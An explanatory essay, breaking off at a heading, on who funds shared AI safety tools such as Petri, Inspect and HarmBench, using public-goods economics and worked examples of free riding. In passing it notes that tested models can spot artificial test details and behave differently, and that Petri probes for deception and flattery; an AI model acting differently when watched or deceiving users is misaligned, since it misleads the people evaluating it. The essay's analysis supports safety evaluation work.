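# Who Pays for Shared AI Safety Tools: Large Developers, Small Developers and the Free-Rider Problem

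## Shared safety tools, and what counts as paying for them

Shared AI safety tools are software, test data and research that more than one developer can use to evaluate the safety of AI models. A developer is any company or nonprofit that trains or releases such models. Many of the tools cost nothing to download, but somebody has to build them, keep them current and pay for the computers they run on. Some developers are hundreds of times larger than others, and simple economic models of such groups predict that the richest members will pay for what everyone uses while the poorest pay nothing. Whether AI developers behave that way depends partly on the facts and partly on what counts as paying.

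Petri, a free toolbox that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests AI models for tendencies such as deception, flattery of the user and cooperation with harmful requests. Suppose a developer with a hundredth of Anthropic's staff and computing power runs Petri on a new model. That developer paid nothing towards building the tool, but it pays for computing every time it runs a test, and it may send back a correction that Anthropic can use. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every one of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it would have needed a similar tool even with no outside users.

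The small developer in this story is invented, but real ones resemble it. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the information company Thomson Reuters built with a technical team of at most three dozen people. The team started from freely available Qwen models and ran all but two of its general benchmarks on Inspect, a free test framework from the British government's AI Security Institute.

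### The tools and their costs

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, or tends to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's work into fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing (deliberate attempts to bring out bad behaviour). Developers can easily share fixed tests and auditing software, but monitoring is probably harder to share because it depends on a developer's own systems and logs.

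A test framework is software that runs tests on a model. It sends the model questions, lets it use other software when the task requires it, records what happens and applies a scoring rule. *DeepSight* (2026) names OpenAI Evals, Inspect, HELM and the lm-evaluation-harness among the general frameworks, and Safety-Eval, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, among those made for safety.

A benchmark is a test made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. HarmBench, for instance, measures whether a model refuses a range of harmful requests. Automated auditing tools, such as Petri, are newer and have no fixed list of questions. One AI model, the auditor, improvises a long conversation with the model being tested, and another, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it.

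Besides software, developers share money and information. In a pooled research fund, several developers contribute money to pay outside researchers. In a threat-information exchange, they tell one another about weaknesses, attacks and accidents. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, finds both at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Felstead also lists pooled computing power as a possible arrangement, partly because it would support smaller developers.

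Creating any of these takes mostly skilled labour. For the legal benchmarks that Thomson Reuters made for its own use, for example, Chen and colleagues recruited specialists in each area of law to write the questions, model answers and scoring guides. An AI model and a senior reviewer then each checked every item.

After release, a safety test needs continual upkeep, because it becomes less useful over time even if nobody changes the code. Petri's first release had 111 scenarios, which Anthropic called a "relatively small" set. Three months later, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more, along with changes to make the tests more realistic. These changes were needed because models can often detect a test from artificial details, and may then behave differently.

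The user pays the running costs. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains Petri, says in its manual *Running Audits* that every audit needs three models. The auditor usually consumes the most text, because it rereads the whole conversation at each turn, and Meridian advises using the strongest available model as judge. A large developer can use its own model as both auditor and judge, but a small one will often have to buy access, quite possibly from the large developer that gave the tool away.

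The manual gives no prices, but studies of other benchmarks give a rough idea of the costs. Those benchmarks test coding or web skills rather than safety, but their costs also come from running expensive models for many steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports an average of $13 per evaluation for its cheapest benchmark. The project skipped one pairing of model and benchmark because it would have cost about $20,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over a popular coding benchmark costs several hundred dollars, and that one pass over a harder benchmark costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive model.

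Developers test repeatedly while they build. Thirty passes at $2,200 each cost $66,000, more than a seventh of Chen and colleagues' estimate of the computing cost of their larger model's final training run (under $450,000). For a developer a hundred times larger, the same sum would be a trivial expense. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of benchmarking is rising, that this burdens small academic groups, and that independent testing has been moving towards private firms with the capital to do it.

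A fund needs money and people to choose and supervise grants. An exchange needs staff to write up incidents and, very likely, lawyers. Felstead's main concern is that competitors who cooperate on safety may attract the attention of antitrust authorities, and that fear of this may be enough to deter them.

### Public goods and club goods

A public good is one that people can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson and gives national defence as an example that meets both conditions for all practical purposes. Members of a club can also use a club good without leaving less for each other, but they can keep non-members out.

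Whether an owner can keep others from using something often depends on choice and expense. The Encyclopedia says, "Exclusion is merely a problem of technology, not of logic." Cable companies can charge for television that broadcasters once sent to everybody, and the owner of a test framework can put it behind a password. The classification below therefore describes how developers share safety tools now, and it could change.

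| Resource | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the owner shut others out? | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source test framework | No | Not from versions already published | Public good |
| Published benchmark | Not directly, but training on it can spoil it | Not after publication | Public good that wears out |
| Open-source auditing tool | Not the code; the computing, yes | Not from the code | Public good with a private running cost |
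| Pooled research fund | The grants, yes; published findings, no | From the grants, yes; from published findings, no | Private grants that produce a public good |
| Members' threat exchange | Mostly no | Yes | Club good |

Benchmarks are the most awkward of the shared tools. Reading HarmBench doesn't make it less useful, but training a model to do well on it might, because the model's score then no longer shows how it would handle harmful requests in general. At first, the damage is limited to the developer that trained on the test. A rival can still learn something from running HarmBench on a model that wasn't trained on it, but everyone loses the ability to compare the two models' scores.

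Training on a benchmark does not always spoil it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods with public safety benchmarks as the explicit target. The best methods also improved results in Petri audits and on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against. So the gains were real, but the researchers needed other, unused tests to confirm them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, likewise includes four safety benchmarks that the developers set aside and did not consult during training. The surest way to keep a benchmark out of training is to keep its questions secret, but then it is no longer a public good, so those who want a test to last have a reason to make it a club good, shared only among members.

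Free software that needs costly computing raises a different problem. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that open AI models are at best "impure" public goods, because few people can afford the hardware to run them. The argument applies only partly to Petri, because any small developer can get the code and could still run an audit with a cheaper judge model, though the results would be noisier. It seems clearest to call the code a public good and each audit a private good that the user pays for.

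Threat information shared only with members looks like a textbook club good, but that label rests on the membership rule alone. Felstead notes that there are very few public details about how the Forum's members exchange information. A large club may be worth less to its members than a small one, because a newly found way around a model's safeguards becomes more dangerous as more people hear of it. People outside the club also benefit, since a member's users are safer when it repairs a weakness.

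Finally, the value of a software tool depends on future updates as well as the code that exists today. Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing AI applications, came from a start-up that OpenAI agreed to buy. The start-up promised to keep maintaining the open-source version for models from many providers, and OpenAI said it would also build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses. Nobody can take back the published code, but an owner could reserve future improvements for its customers. Tests in this field go out of date quickly, so those improvements may be most of the tool's value.

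### Endowment: which developer is the rich one?

In economics, a party's endowment is the resources it has before it decides what to contribute. A developer's endowment is its money, computing power and skilled staff. Economic models usually treat endowment as a single number, although a real developer's endowment cannot be reduced to one.

Thomson Reuters is hard to classify as a large or small developer. Its model team had three dozen people and never more than 368 processors, which makes it a small developer, but the team belongs to a large multinational. Whether "the developer" is rich or poor depends on which of the two one means, and outsiders can't see how much of the parent company's money the team could have spent on shared tools.

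The difficulty remains when the boundary is clear. Here are three invented developers, ranked from 1 (most) to 3 (least) on four measures.

| Developer | Revenue | Profit | Computing power | Staff who work on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established publisher with a model team | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Fast-growing AI start-up with heavy losses | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Nonprofit with time on a public supercomputer | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

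Each of the four measures puts the developers in a different order. The richest developer is the publisher by the first two and the start-up by the other two, so whether the richest developer contributes the most may depend on the measure. Profit is probably the worst guide, because a company that loses money can still spend very large sums from its investors. Which of the other measures is sensible depends on whether the developer is contributing money, as with dues, or staff time, as with code.

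### Contribution, in money and as a share

A contribution is what a party gives towards the shared good. One can measure it as an amount or as a share of the giver's endowment, and the two measures can rank givers differently. Suppose a large developer has $1 billion to spend and gives $5 million to a shared fund, while a small one has $10 million and gives $200,000. The large developer has given 25 times as much money, but only 0.5% of its endowment, compared with 2% for the small developer.

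The large developer pays more than the small one but gives up a smaller share of its endowment whenever the ratio of their contributions is greater than 1 but less than the ratio of their endowments. In the example, the contribution ratio is 25 and the endowment ratio is 100, so the large developer pays 96% of the fund but holds 99% of the combined endowment. The economist Mancur Olson claimed that richer members bear a disproportionate share of the cost. That claim fails here if cost is measured against endowment, even though the large developer pays for nearly all of the fund.

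Contributions of code, test data, computing power or staff time are harder to measure than money. One could count what the work cost the giver or what it saves everyone else, and for a popular tool the second figure may be far larger. The giver might also have spent some of that money anyway. If Anthropic needed Petri for its own models, one could argue that its real contribution was the extra effort of making the tool usable by outsiders, plus whatever advantage it gave up to competitors. That seems too strict as a general rule, since users get the whole tool, but it is a fair reason not to count entire development budgets as contributions.

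A developer that spends money on the safety of its own model is not contributing to a shared tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which independent outside experts examine a developer's confidential information to check its safety claims. Such an audit may benefit the public a good deal, but it covers only the developer that commissions it, and rivals cannot reuse it on their own models.

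Thinking Machines, a young developer, reports in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it had four outside organisations test its Inkling models before release, which was work on its own product. It also announced grants for safety research by others. Those would be a contribution to shared safety work, though they may also bring users to Tinker, the company's platform for customising models.

### Who is a free rider?

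A free rider is a party that benefits from a shared good and could contribute to it, but gives nothing. A list of non-payers will usually include many parties that don't meet all three conditions.

A developer shut out of a threat-information exchange pays no dues and receives none of the information. A developer that never runs Petri is not a user of it. When working out who pays, it is more useful to count as beneficiaries only those who use the tool or its results. Everyone is better off if Petri helps Anthropic catch a dangerous fault, but counting that benefit would make nearly every developer in the world a beneficiary of every safety test, and the term would no longer distinguish one developer from another.

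Others contribute work instead of money, which a list of cash donors would miss. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research assistants, is built on Inspect and introduces agent-eval, free software that adds leaderboards and cost accounting to any suite of tests in Inspect's format. The Allen Institute for AI tests its Olmo models on other people's benchmarks and publishes Safety-Eval.

A free rider, then, is a developer of any size that uses the tool, has money or staff to spare and gives nothing back. Tan and colleagues complain that evaluations and tools from volunteer communities often end up enriching large firms whose own commitment to open source is "tenuous at best". A large firm has less excuse than a small start-up, but either is a free rider if it tests its models with volunteers' software and returns neither money nor code despite having some to spare.

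## Why the standard model expects the richest developer to pay

The prediction that the richest developers will pay for shared tools comes from a standard economic model with four premises.

1. The tool is a public good. Each developer cares only about how much of it exists in total, and gets nothing else out of giving.
2. Developers value the tool alike, and a dollar spent on it produces the same amount whoever spends it.
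3. Each developer decides alone how much to give, taking what the others give as fixed.
4. Each developer pays out of its own wealth and keeps whatever it doesn't give.

If developers also want more of everything as they get richer, richer contributors give more than poorer ones, both in money and as a share of their wealth. If wealth is unequal enough, the poorest developers give nothing.

The second premise, that developers value the tool alike, means that they have the same tastes. They may still be willing to pay different prices. A developer with a billion dollars gives up very little by spending one million, while a developer with five million may need that million for salaries. The richer developer is therefore willing to pay more for the same improvement, and the whole result comes from that difference.

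### From Olson's landowners to a theorem

The argument goes back to Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which uses the example of landowners lobbying for a property tax cut. The owner of a vast estate saves far more from a given cut than the owner of a cottage, and so will pay for more lobbying. Once the estate owner has bought as much as seems worthwhile, there is already more lobbying than the cottage owner would have paid for, so the cottage owner has no reason to add any. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and later economists call it the exploitation hypothesis.

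Olson measured a member's size by how much that member stood to gain. This is nearly the same as wealth for property tax, but it might not be for a safety tool, so the second premise is needed to get from "the developer with the most at stake" to "the richest developer".

The simplest version of the argument also implies that the largest member pays for everything. In a footnote, Olson thanked the economist Richard Zeckhauser for pointing out that this is usually too extreme, because of what economists call income effects. A member who has already paid a lot has less money left and is less willing to spend it, while a member who gets the good free is in effect richer and may want to buy a little more of it.

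Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) worked this out for military alliances, using two imaginary countries. Without an alliance, Big Atlantis would buy more defence than Little Atlantis. If they form an alliance and keep buying as much as before, each has more defence than it thinks worth the price, so both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total falls to what it would have bought alone. That is still more than Little Atlantis wanted, so Little Atlantis pays nothing.

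That version leaves out income effects. To include them, Olson and Zeckhauser suppose that the two countries have the same tastes and income per head, but Big Atlantis is twice the size and pays twice as much. Both enjoy the same total defence, so one more unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, yet it costs each country the same. So either the big country will want to buy more or the small one will want to buy less, and the big country's share rises above two thirds. Olson and Zeckhauser call a country's burden "disproportionate" when its share of the costs is larger than its share of the benefits.

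They allow one exception. In all-out war, they think, a country might want defence so badly that it does not cut its own spending when its allies spend more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American mobilisation gave it more and more protection. The nearest equivalent for developers would probably be an emergency in which each wanted every safety test it could get.

The modern form of the model came two decades later, in *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). The paper showed that under very weak assumptions the model has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. It also extended the economist Peter Warr's surprising 1983 result about what happens when money moves between contributors. Most graduate courses in public economics now teach these results, according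 to *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007). *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) lists some of economists' uses of the model, which range from household spending to open-source software.

### Working out who pays

Suppose a developer has wealth w. It gives some of this to the shared tool and keeps the rest, x, for its own spending. G is the total supply of the tool, counting everyone's contributions. The developer's satisfaction, or utility, is

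x × G^a

where a is the strength of its preference for the tool compared with everything else. A developer with no money left, or with no tool at all, has a utility of zero, so it wants some of both.

Now let the developer give one more dollar. Its own spending falls by a dollar, which costs it G^a in utility. The tool grows by a dollar, which adds a × x × G^(a−1). The gain is larger than the loss as long as a × x is greater than G, so the developer keeps giving until

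x = G/a.

The developer's own wealth no longer appears in this equation. G and a are the same for every developer, so every contributor keeps the same amount for itself, however rich it was at the start. Anything it has above G/a goes to the tool. A developer that starts with less than G/a would prefer to take money out of the tool, but it can't, so it gives nothing.

G/a is therefore the wealth cutoff for contributing. A developer with wealth w above the cutoff gives w − G/a. Richer contributors give more, both in total and as a fraction of their wealth, because each contributor keeps the same amount, G/a, which is a smaller share of a richer developer's wealth.

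To find G, add up the contributions. If m developers contribute and their combined wealth is W, then G = W − m × G/a, which rearranges to

G = aW / (a + m).

The easiest way to find out which developers contribute is to guess and check. Take three developers with wealth 1, 2 and 3, and let a = 1. If all three contributed, G would be 6/4, or 1.5, and each would have to keep 1.5. The poorest has only 1, so it can't be a contributor. If the other two contribute, G is 5/3 and each keeps 5/3, so the middle developer gives 1/3 and the richest gives 4/3. The poorest is below the cutoff of 5/3 and gives 0, so this guess is consistent. The richest can't be the only contributor, because G would then be 1.5 and the middle developer, with 2, would want to contribute too.

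The richest developer has half of the group's wealth and pays 80% of the bill. It gives up 44% of its own wealth, while the middle developer gives up 17%.

*Aggregative Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003) shows why the model has only one equilibrium. As the total G rises, the amount each developer would want to give at that total falls until it reaches zero, then stays there. In equilibrium, these amounts must add up to G. Their sum never increases as G rises, so it can equal G only once.

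### Moving money between contributors

If 0.2 moves from the richest developer to the middle one, the three developers' wealth becomes 1, 2.2 and 2.8. The two contributors still have 5 between them, so G is still 5/3 and each still keeps 5/3. The middle developer's contribution rises from about 0.33 to 0.53, and the richest developer's falls from about 1.33 to 1.13. Each contribution changes by exactly the 0.2 transferred, so the tool's funding and what each developer spends on itself stay the same.

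This is Warr's surprising neutrality result. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed that it doesn't depend on the particular formula for utility, but Ley (1996), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, explains that it holds only if nobody loses more than they were giving. Suppose instead that the middle developer, which was giving 1/3, loses 0.5 to the richest, so that wealth is 1, 1.5 and 3.5. The middle developer stops contributing and the richest pays for everything, but the more unequal group produces more of the tool, with G rising to 1.75.

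Moving money from a contributor to a non-contributor lowers G. If the richest developer gives 0.2 to the poorest, G falls to 1.6, because the poorest is still below the cutoff and spends it all on itself. If the model is right, investors can put their next billion into any of the leading contributors without changing the total spent on shared tools, but that total will be lower if they put the money into a start-up that contributes nothing.

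Real contributions are unlikely to cancel out to the last dollar. Bernheim (1986) took this kind of result as a reason to doubt the first premise, that people care about their own gifts only through the total, and argued that it has "untenable implications". A developer that also gains a reputation from its contribution, or a tool suited to its own models, would not cut back by a dollar for each dollar others add. The calculation also assumes that developers know one another's circumstances, but most AI developers can only guess at what their rivals have to spend. Barbieri and Malueg note that economists understand the full-information case well and know less about what happens without full information.

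### Four developers of very unequal size

The three developers above are closer in wealth than real ones, and with a = 1 the richest spends nearly half of its money on the tool. An invented case closer to AI has four developers with wealth of 100, 40, 10 and 1, and a = 0.02, so a developer on its own would spend about 2% of its wealth on the tool. If each unit is $10 million, the richest has $1 billion and the poorest has $10 million.

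Suppose only the richest developer contributes. Then G = 0.02 × 100 / 1.02, or about 1.96, and the cutoff is 100 / 1.02, or about 98.04. The second developer has 40, which is far below the cutoff.

| Wealth | Pays | Keeps | What $1 more of the tool is worth to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.96 | 98.04 | $1.00 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | $0.41 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | $0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $0.01 |

The richest developer spends $19.6 million and the other three spend nothing. The second-richest would pay only if its wealth exceeded the richest developer's divided by 1.02.

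Cornes and Hartley's terms give another way to check this. A party's "standalone value" is what it would supply if it were the only contributor, and its "dropout value" is the total supply at which it stops contributing. The second developer's dropout value is 0.02 × 40, or 0.8. The richest developer's standalone value is 1.96, which is more than 0.8, so the second developer contributes nothing.

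Even a developer nearly as rich as the richest pays much less. If the second developer had 99 instead, both would contribute and the cutoff would be about 98.5. The richest would give 1.49 and the second 0.49, so a developer that is 1% poorer would pay about a third as much. Taken literally, the model predicts a single payer for a group like the original one, rather than contributions that decrease gradually from the richest developer to the poorest.

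This result doesn't depend on choosing a = 0.02. The second developer contributes only if it has more than the richest would have left after paying for the tool alone. For a developer with 40 to pay anything, the richest would have to be willing to spend more than 60 of its 100 on the tool, which requires an a above 1.5. No developer plausibly spends 60% of its resources on shared safety tools. As long as such tools are a small part of developers' budgets, the cutoff for contributing will be just below the richest developer's wealth.

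This makes the literal prediction easy to refute. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes Safety-Eval, is surely much poorer than Google or OpenAI, so the four premises can't all be true here. Perhaps the Institute cares more about such tools than its size would suggest, is better at making them, gets something else from publishing them, or is spending a donor's money. The model doesn't show which explanation is right, but it implies that something other than the Institute's own wealth explains why it publishes the tool.

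### Too little of the tool

The last column of the table also shows that the group spends too little on the tool. One more dollar would be worth $1.00 to the richest developer and $0.52 to the other three together, for a total of $1.52. But no developer has a reason to spend it. The richest counts only its own benefit, which would just equal the dollar spent, and each of the others would get $0.41 or less of value for its dollar.

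The efficient level is where one more dollar of spending is worth exactly a dollar to all the developers combined. With this utility function, it depends only on the group's combined wealth of 151 and equals 0.02 × 151 / 1.02, or about 2.96. The actual supply, 1.96, is about a third below that. Olson and Zeckhauser found a wartime exception to their result about burdens, but no exception to this shortfall. Members of an alliance who decide separately will always supply too little, as long as they would still value having more.

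Inequality makes the shortfall smaller. If the same 151 were split equally, each developer would have 37.75, all four would contribute, and G would be only about 0.75. This fits Olson's argument that a group with one very large member is more likely to get some of the good and less likely to fall badly short. So anyone who wants shared tools to exist at all might welcome a very rich developer, even if the split of costs looks unfair.

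In this example, bargaining among the four developers could fix the shortage, but the richest would still pay most of the cost. If each gave the same 1.96% of its wealth, the total would be exactly 2.96, and the richest would get a better tool while paying no more than it does now. But the second developer would pay 0.78 for an improvement worth only about 0.33 to it, so it would prefer to keep riding free. In a deal that left none of the three smaller developers worse off than before, the richest would have to pay at least 2.54, or 86% of the cost.

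The third premise rules out another possibility, that the richest developer could get the second developer to pay by refusing to contribute. If the richest could commit to giving nothing, the second developer would supply 0.78 alone, and the richest would be slightly better off than when it pays for 1.96 itself. But nobody should believe the refusal, because once the second developer had paid its 0.78, the richest would find the tool far too small for its own needs and would want to add another 1.19. The second developer can predict this, so it waits for the richest to pay.

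Olson and Zeckhauser make the same point about alliances. A large country that withholds its contribution hurts itself most, and it gains little by bargaining hard because a small ally can't add much anyway. This argument seems weaker for companies than for countries facing invasion. A developer that kept future improvements to a free tool to itself would protect its own testing while leaving the others without those improvements. The first premise would then fail along with the third.

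### What happens in large groups

The fraction of developers that pays shrinks towards zero as the group grows, a result from Andreoni's (1988) *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*.

The textbook chapter *Altruism, Free Riding, and Crowding Out of Private Charity* explains why only the richest members keep contributing as a group grows. Each contributor gives the difference between its wealth and a cutoff. When new members join, those above the cutoff contribute too, which raises the total. The cutoff rises with the total, so contributors who were only just above it stop giving. This continues until the only contributors left are those whose wealth is very close to the highest in the group.

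Suppose a = 1 and ten developers have wealth of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Four of them pay. With a hundred developers, their wealth spread evenly from 1 to 100, thirteen pay. With a thousand, spread evenly from 0.1 to 100, forty-four pay. The share who pay falls from 40% to about 4%. If a = 0.02 instead, one, two and six developers pay in the three cases.

The total also grows little as the group expands. With a = 1, it rises from 68 to about 96 when the group becomes a hundred times larger, because nearly everything a new contributor adds replaces something an existing contributor was giving.

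Andreoni took this as evidence against the model, at least for charity. Ley puts reported donations in the United States at about 2% of national income, and they don't come only from a few of the richest people. Andreoni concluded that the model has "little, if any, predictive power" and that economists must allow for other motives for giving.

That criticism may apply less to AI developers. Far fewer companies could build a serious evaluation tool than people could give to charity, and companies have to justify their spending to investors, which private donors don't. But companies also have motives that the standard model omits, such as attracting researchers and customers. The large-group result is probably most useful for the many small developers that fine-tune other people's models. If the standard model is even roughly right about them, adding another thousand will bring almost no new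 money for shared tools.

### Is it exploitation?

In the example with wealth of 1, 2 and 3, each contributor ends up with 5/3 to spend on itself, and the free rider has 1. All three have the same tool, so the free rider is the worst off, and it would be odd to say that it had exploited the other two.

This holds whenever the four premises do. Faias and colleagues prove that all contributors end up with equal utility, whatever their initial wealth, and that non-contributors end up with less. In this model, the only reason a developer does not contribute is that its wealth is below the cutoff.

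The richest developer might reasonably want the others to contribute, but their free riding leaves it no worse off than if they did not exist. In the four-developer case, it spends 1.96 either way.

This defence leaves out competition between developers. Olson distinguished firms in a market, which would like their rivals to disappear, from groups seeking an ordinary shared good, which usually welcome new members. AI developers are both at once. If a free safety tool lets a small rival win a customer that the large developer would otherwise have had, the large developer has paid for part of its own loss, which the model does not account for.

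"Exploitation" fits here in the narrow sense of a disproportionate burden, as Olson and Zeckhauser used it. The richest of the four developers bears all of the cost and gets about 66% of the benefit, measured by how much each developer values one more dollar's worth of the tool. Olson used the word for this kind of mismatch, but he called its moral overtones "unfortunate" and denied that any general moral conclusion follows from the logic.

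"Disproportionate" is a better word than "exploitation", which suggests a victim. If any developer in the three-developer example has a grievance, it is the richest, against the middle one. The richest starts with 3 and the middle developer with 2, but both use the same tool and have the same amount left once it is paid for.

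## When stakes, skill or the kind of tool matter more than wealth

AI developers differ in how much they value a shared tool and in how much of it they can produce per dollar. The wealth-only model leaves out both differences. A company that sells a medical assistant to hospitals probably cares more about safety tests than one that sells a game. A team that has already built several test frameworks can probably build the next one for less than a beginner could.

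Economists have added a hypothesis to Olson's for each of these differences. If parties differ only in how much they value the good, the party that values it most pays the most. If they differ only in productivity, or how much of the good they produce per unit of resources spent, the most productive party pays the most.

Both hypotheses follow from the formula for the wealth-only model with one addition. Let p be a developer's productivity, so that each dollar it gives adds p to the tool. Both a and p can now differ from one developer to the next. A dollar given costs the developer as much utility as before but does p times as much good, so it keeps giving until

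x = G/(a × p).

A developer contributes only if it starts with more than that, so its a × p × w must be greater than G. Because wealth, preference and productivity multiply, a developer with half the wealth of another, twice the preference and the same productivity starts contributing at the same point.

### How the poorest can end up paying most

In another example, the three developers again have wealth 1, 2 and 3, and the poorest cares most about the tool. Their preferences, a, are 1, 1/3 and 1/6, and p is 1 for all of them. If only the two poorer developers contribute, the poorest keeps G and the middle one keeps 3G, so together they give (1 − G) + (2 − 3G). This must equal G, so G is 3/5. The richest developer's a × p × w is 1/2, which is less than 3/5, so it contributes nothing, as assumed.

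If all three instead care equally (a = 1) but have productivities of 1, 1/3 and 1/6, the poorest again keeps G and the middle one 3G, but the middle developer's money produces only a third as much. So G = (1 − G) + (2 − 3G)/3, which gives G = 5/9. The middle developer spends 1/3 but adds only 1/9 to the tool.

| Wealth | Spends if all are alike | Spends if preferences are 1, 1/3, 1/6 | Spends if productivities are 1, 1/3, 1/6 |
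|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2/5 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 0 | 0 |

The poorest developer pays most in both of the new cases, and the richest pays nothing.

Gaps in wealth between real developers are much larger than three to one, so a poorer developer would pay in place of a richer one only if they differed more in preference or skill. In the earlier example with wealth of 100, 40, 10 and 1, the richest developer paid for everything. The developer with 10 would take over the whole cost only if it cared 12.5 times as much about the tool as the richest did, and it would then spend a fifth of its wealth on it. A start-up with investors is unlikely to do that, but a safety research nonprofit might.

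A developer that pays for the tool because of its skill gives up less of its wealth. If the developer with a wealth of 10 were just over ten times as productive as the richest, it could supply the whole tool for about 2% of its wealth. A tenfold gap sounds implausible for ordinary programming, but less so if the small developer has already built the tool for itself and only needs to tidy it up and publish it.

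Differences in skill also make "exploitation" a more fitting word than it was in the wealth-only model, where all contributors ended up equally well off. Suppose three developers each have wealth of 1 and the same preferences, with a = 1, but productivities of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. They spend 0, 1/6 and 4/9. All three use the same tool, but the most skilled keeps only 5/9 of its wealth while the least skilled keeps all of it. A developer that foresaw this might avoid becoming known for making good shared tools.

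Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* leaves out income effects. Each party in its model gains some value if a computer system works, and pays a cost for each unit of effort it puts in. When reliability depends on the parties' total effort, the party with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work, even if another party could do it for less. Suppose a large developer values a working system at 100 and pays 20 per unit of effort, while a small one values it at 30 and pays 10. The large developer has the higher ratio, 5 against 3, so it does the work at twice the cost. Both could gain if the large developer paid the small one to do the work instead.

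Even without income effects, size would still affect who pays, because large parties usually have more at stake, as Olson's estate owner did. A developer with a hundred million users has more to lose from a missed fault than one with ten thousand. So if the largest developers pay, that alone won't show whether wealth or stakes led them to.

### Private co-benefits

A private co-benefit is a gain that goes only to the contributor. In theory it works like a stronger preference for the shared good, because the contributor gets this gain on top of its share of the improvement. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, gives the example of Portugal, which was still holding colonies, a burden not all its NATO allies had. Portugal spent 7.7% of its national product on defence, a larger share than the much richer Britain, France or Germany, while tiny Luxembourg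 spent 1.7%.

A developer that pays for a shared safety tool might gain credibility with customers and regulators, who can rerun its tests themselves. It might find it easier to recruit researchers who want outsiders to see and use their work. It might also gain influence over how everyone tests models, because if its tool becomes the standard, so will its definition of dangerous behaviour, which its own models and internal software already fit.

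If a developer gets back r dollars' worth of private gain for each dollar it gives, that dollar costs it only 1 − r, which has the same effect as multiplying its productivity by 1/(1 − r). In the four-developer example, if the richest gets nothing back, the developer with 40 starts contributing once it recovers about 59 cents on the dollar, and the developer with 10 once it recovers about 90 cents. At a full dollar, a developer would give even if it had no use for the tool, and the gift would be closer to advertising.

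Developers can gain credibility and influence by sharing safety tools, but these gains don't clearly favour rich or poor developers. An unknown start-up may gain more credibility from a well-made test than Google would. Famous developers probably gain more influence, since others are more likely to adopt their tools.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms investing heavily in reducing risks, for instance by delaying a release for more tests, may also lose ground to firms that put speed first. Sharing a tool adds a different disadvantage, because rivals get it too.

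Models of AI races rarely help with this problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, safety advances at a fixed rate set outside the model, so neither firm decides whether to pay for it. Models of AI supply chains are more useful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one company that provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider's safety training helps every firm, while a firm's own safety training helps only that firm.

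In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates do not fully repay it for the value it creates. The model covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes, and training rather than test tools. But the same reasoning suggests that competition could lead a developer to spend heavily on its own safety work but little on shared tools, since an advantage over rivals disappears once they have it too.

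*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a smaller group, in which a generalist developer and a specialist each invest in the same technology and share the revenue, so each earns something from work that also helps the other. Users of a free test framework don't share revenue this way, so whoever pays for it depends on indirect rewards such as reputation.

### Can this theory explain anything at all?

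The theory offers so many reasons to pay that it may seem able to fit any outcome, and it explains nothing when used that way. For example, one can say that a small developer must have cared a lot or been very good at the work if it releases a tool, and say the opposite if it releases nothing.

The hypotheses become useful if researchers measure stakes, skill and visibility before they look at who paid, because each then makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

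| Explanation | What to measure first | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Revenue, computing power or staff | Among developers with similar stakes and skills, the richest pays most |
| Preference | Share of revenue at risk from a safety failure | Among equally rich developers, the most exposed pays most, and pays more after a new testing law |
| Productivity | Cost of earlier tools of similar quality | The cheapest producer does most of the work, and gives code rather than cash |
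| Private co-benefit | How visible each kind of gift is | Developers give more to tools that carry their name than to anonymous funds |

The most informative cases are those where the explanations for who pays predict different behavior. Every explanation predicts that a rich developer with safety-critical products and an excellent testing team will pay, so its payment is little help in choosing between them. A poor developer with high stakes and ordinary skills would be a better test, as would a rich one with little to lose. Cash contributions can help separate stakes from skill, because a developer that cares a great deal but is bad at making tests could fund somebody else's, while a skilled developer with no strong interest has little reason to.

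### When contributions add up

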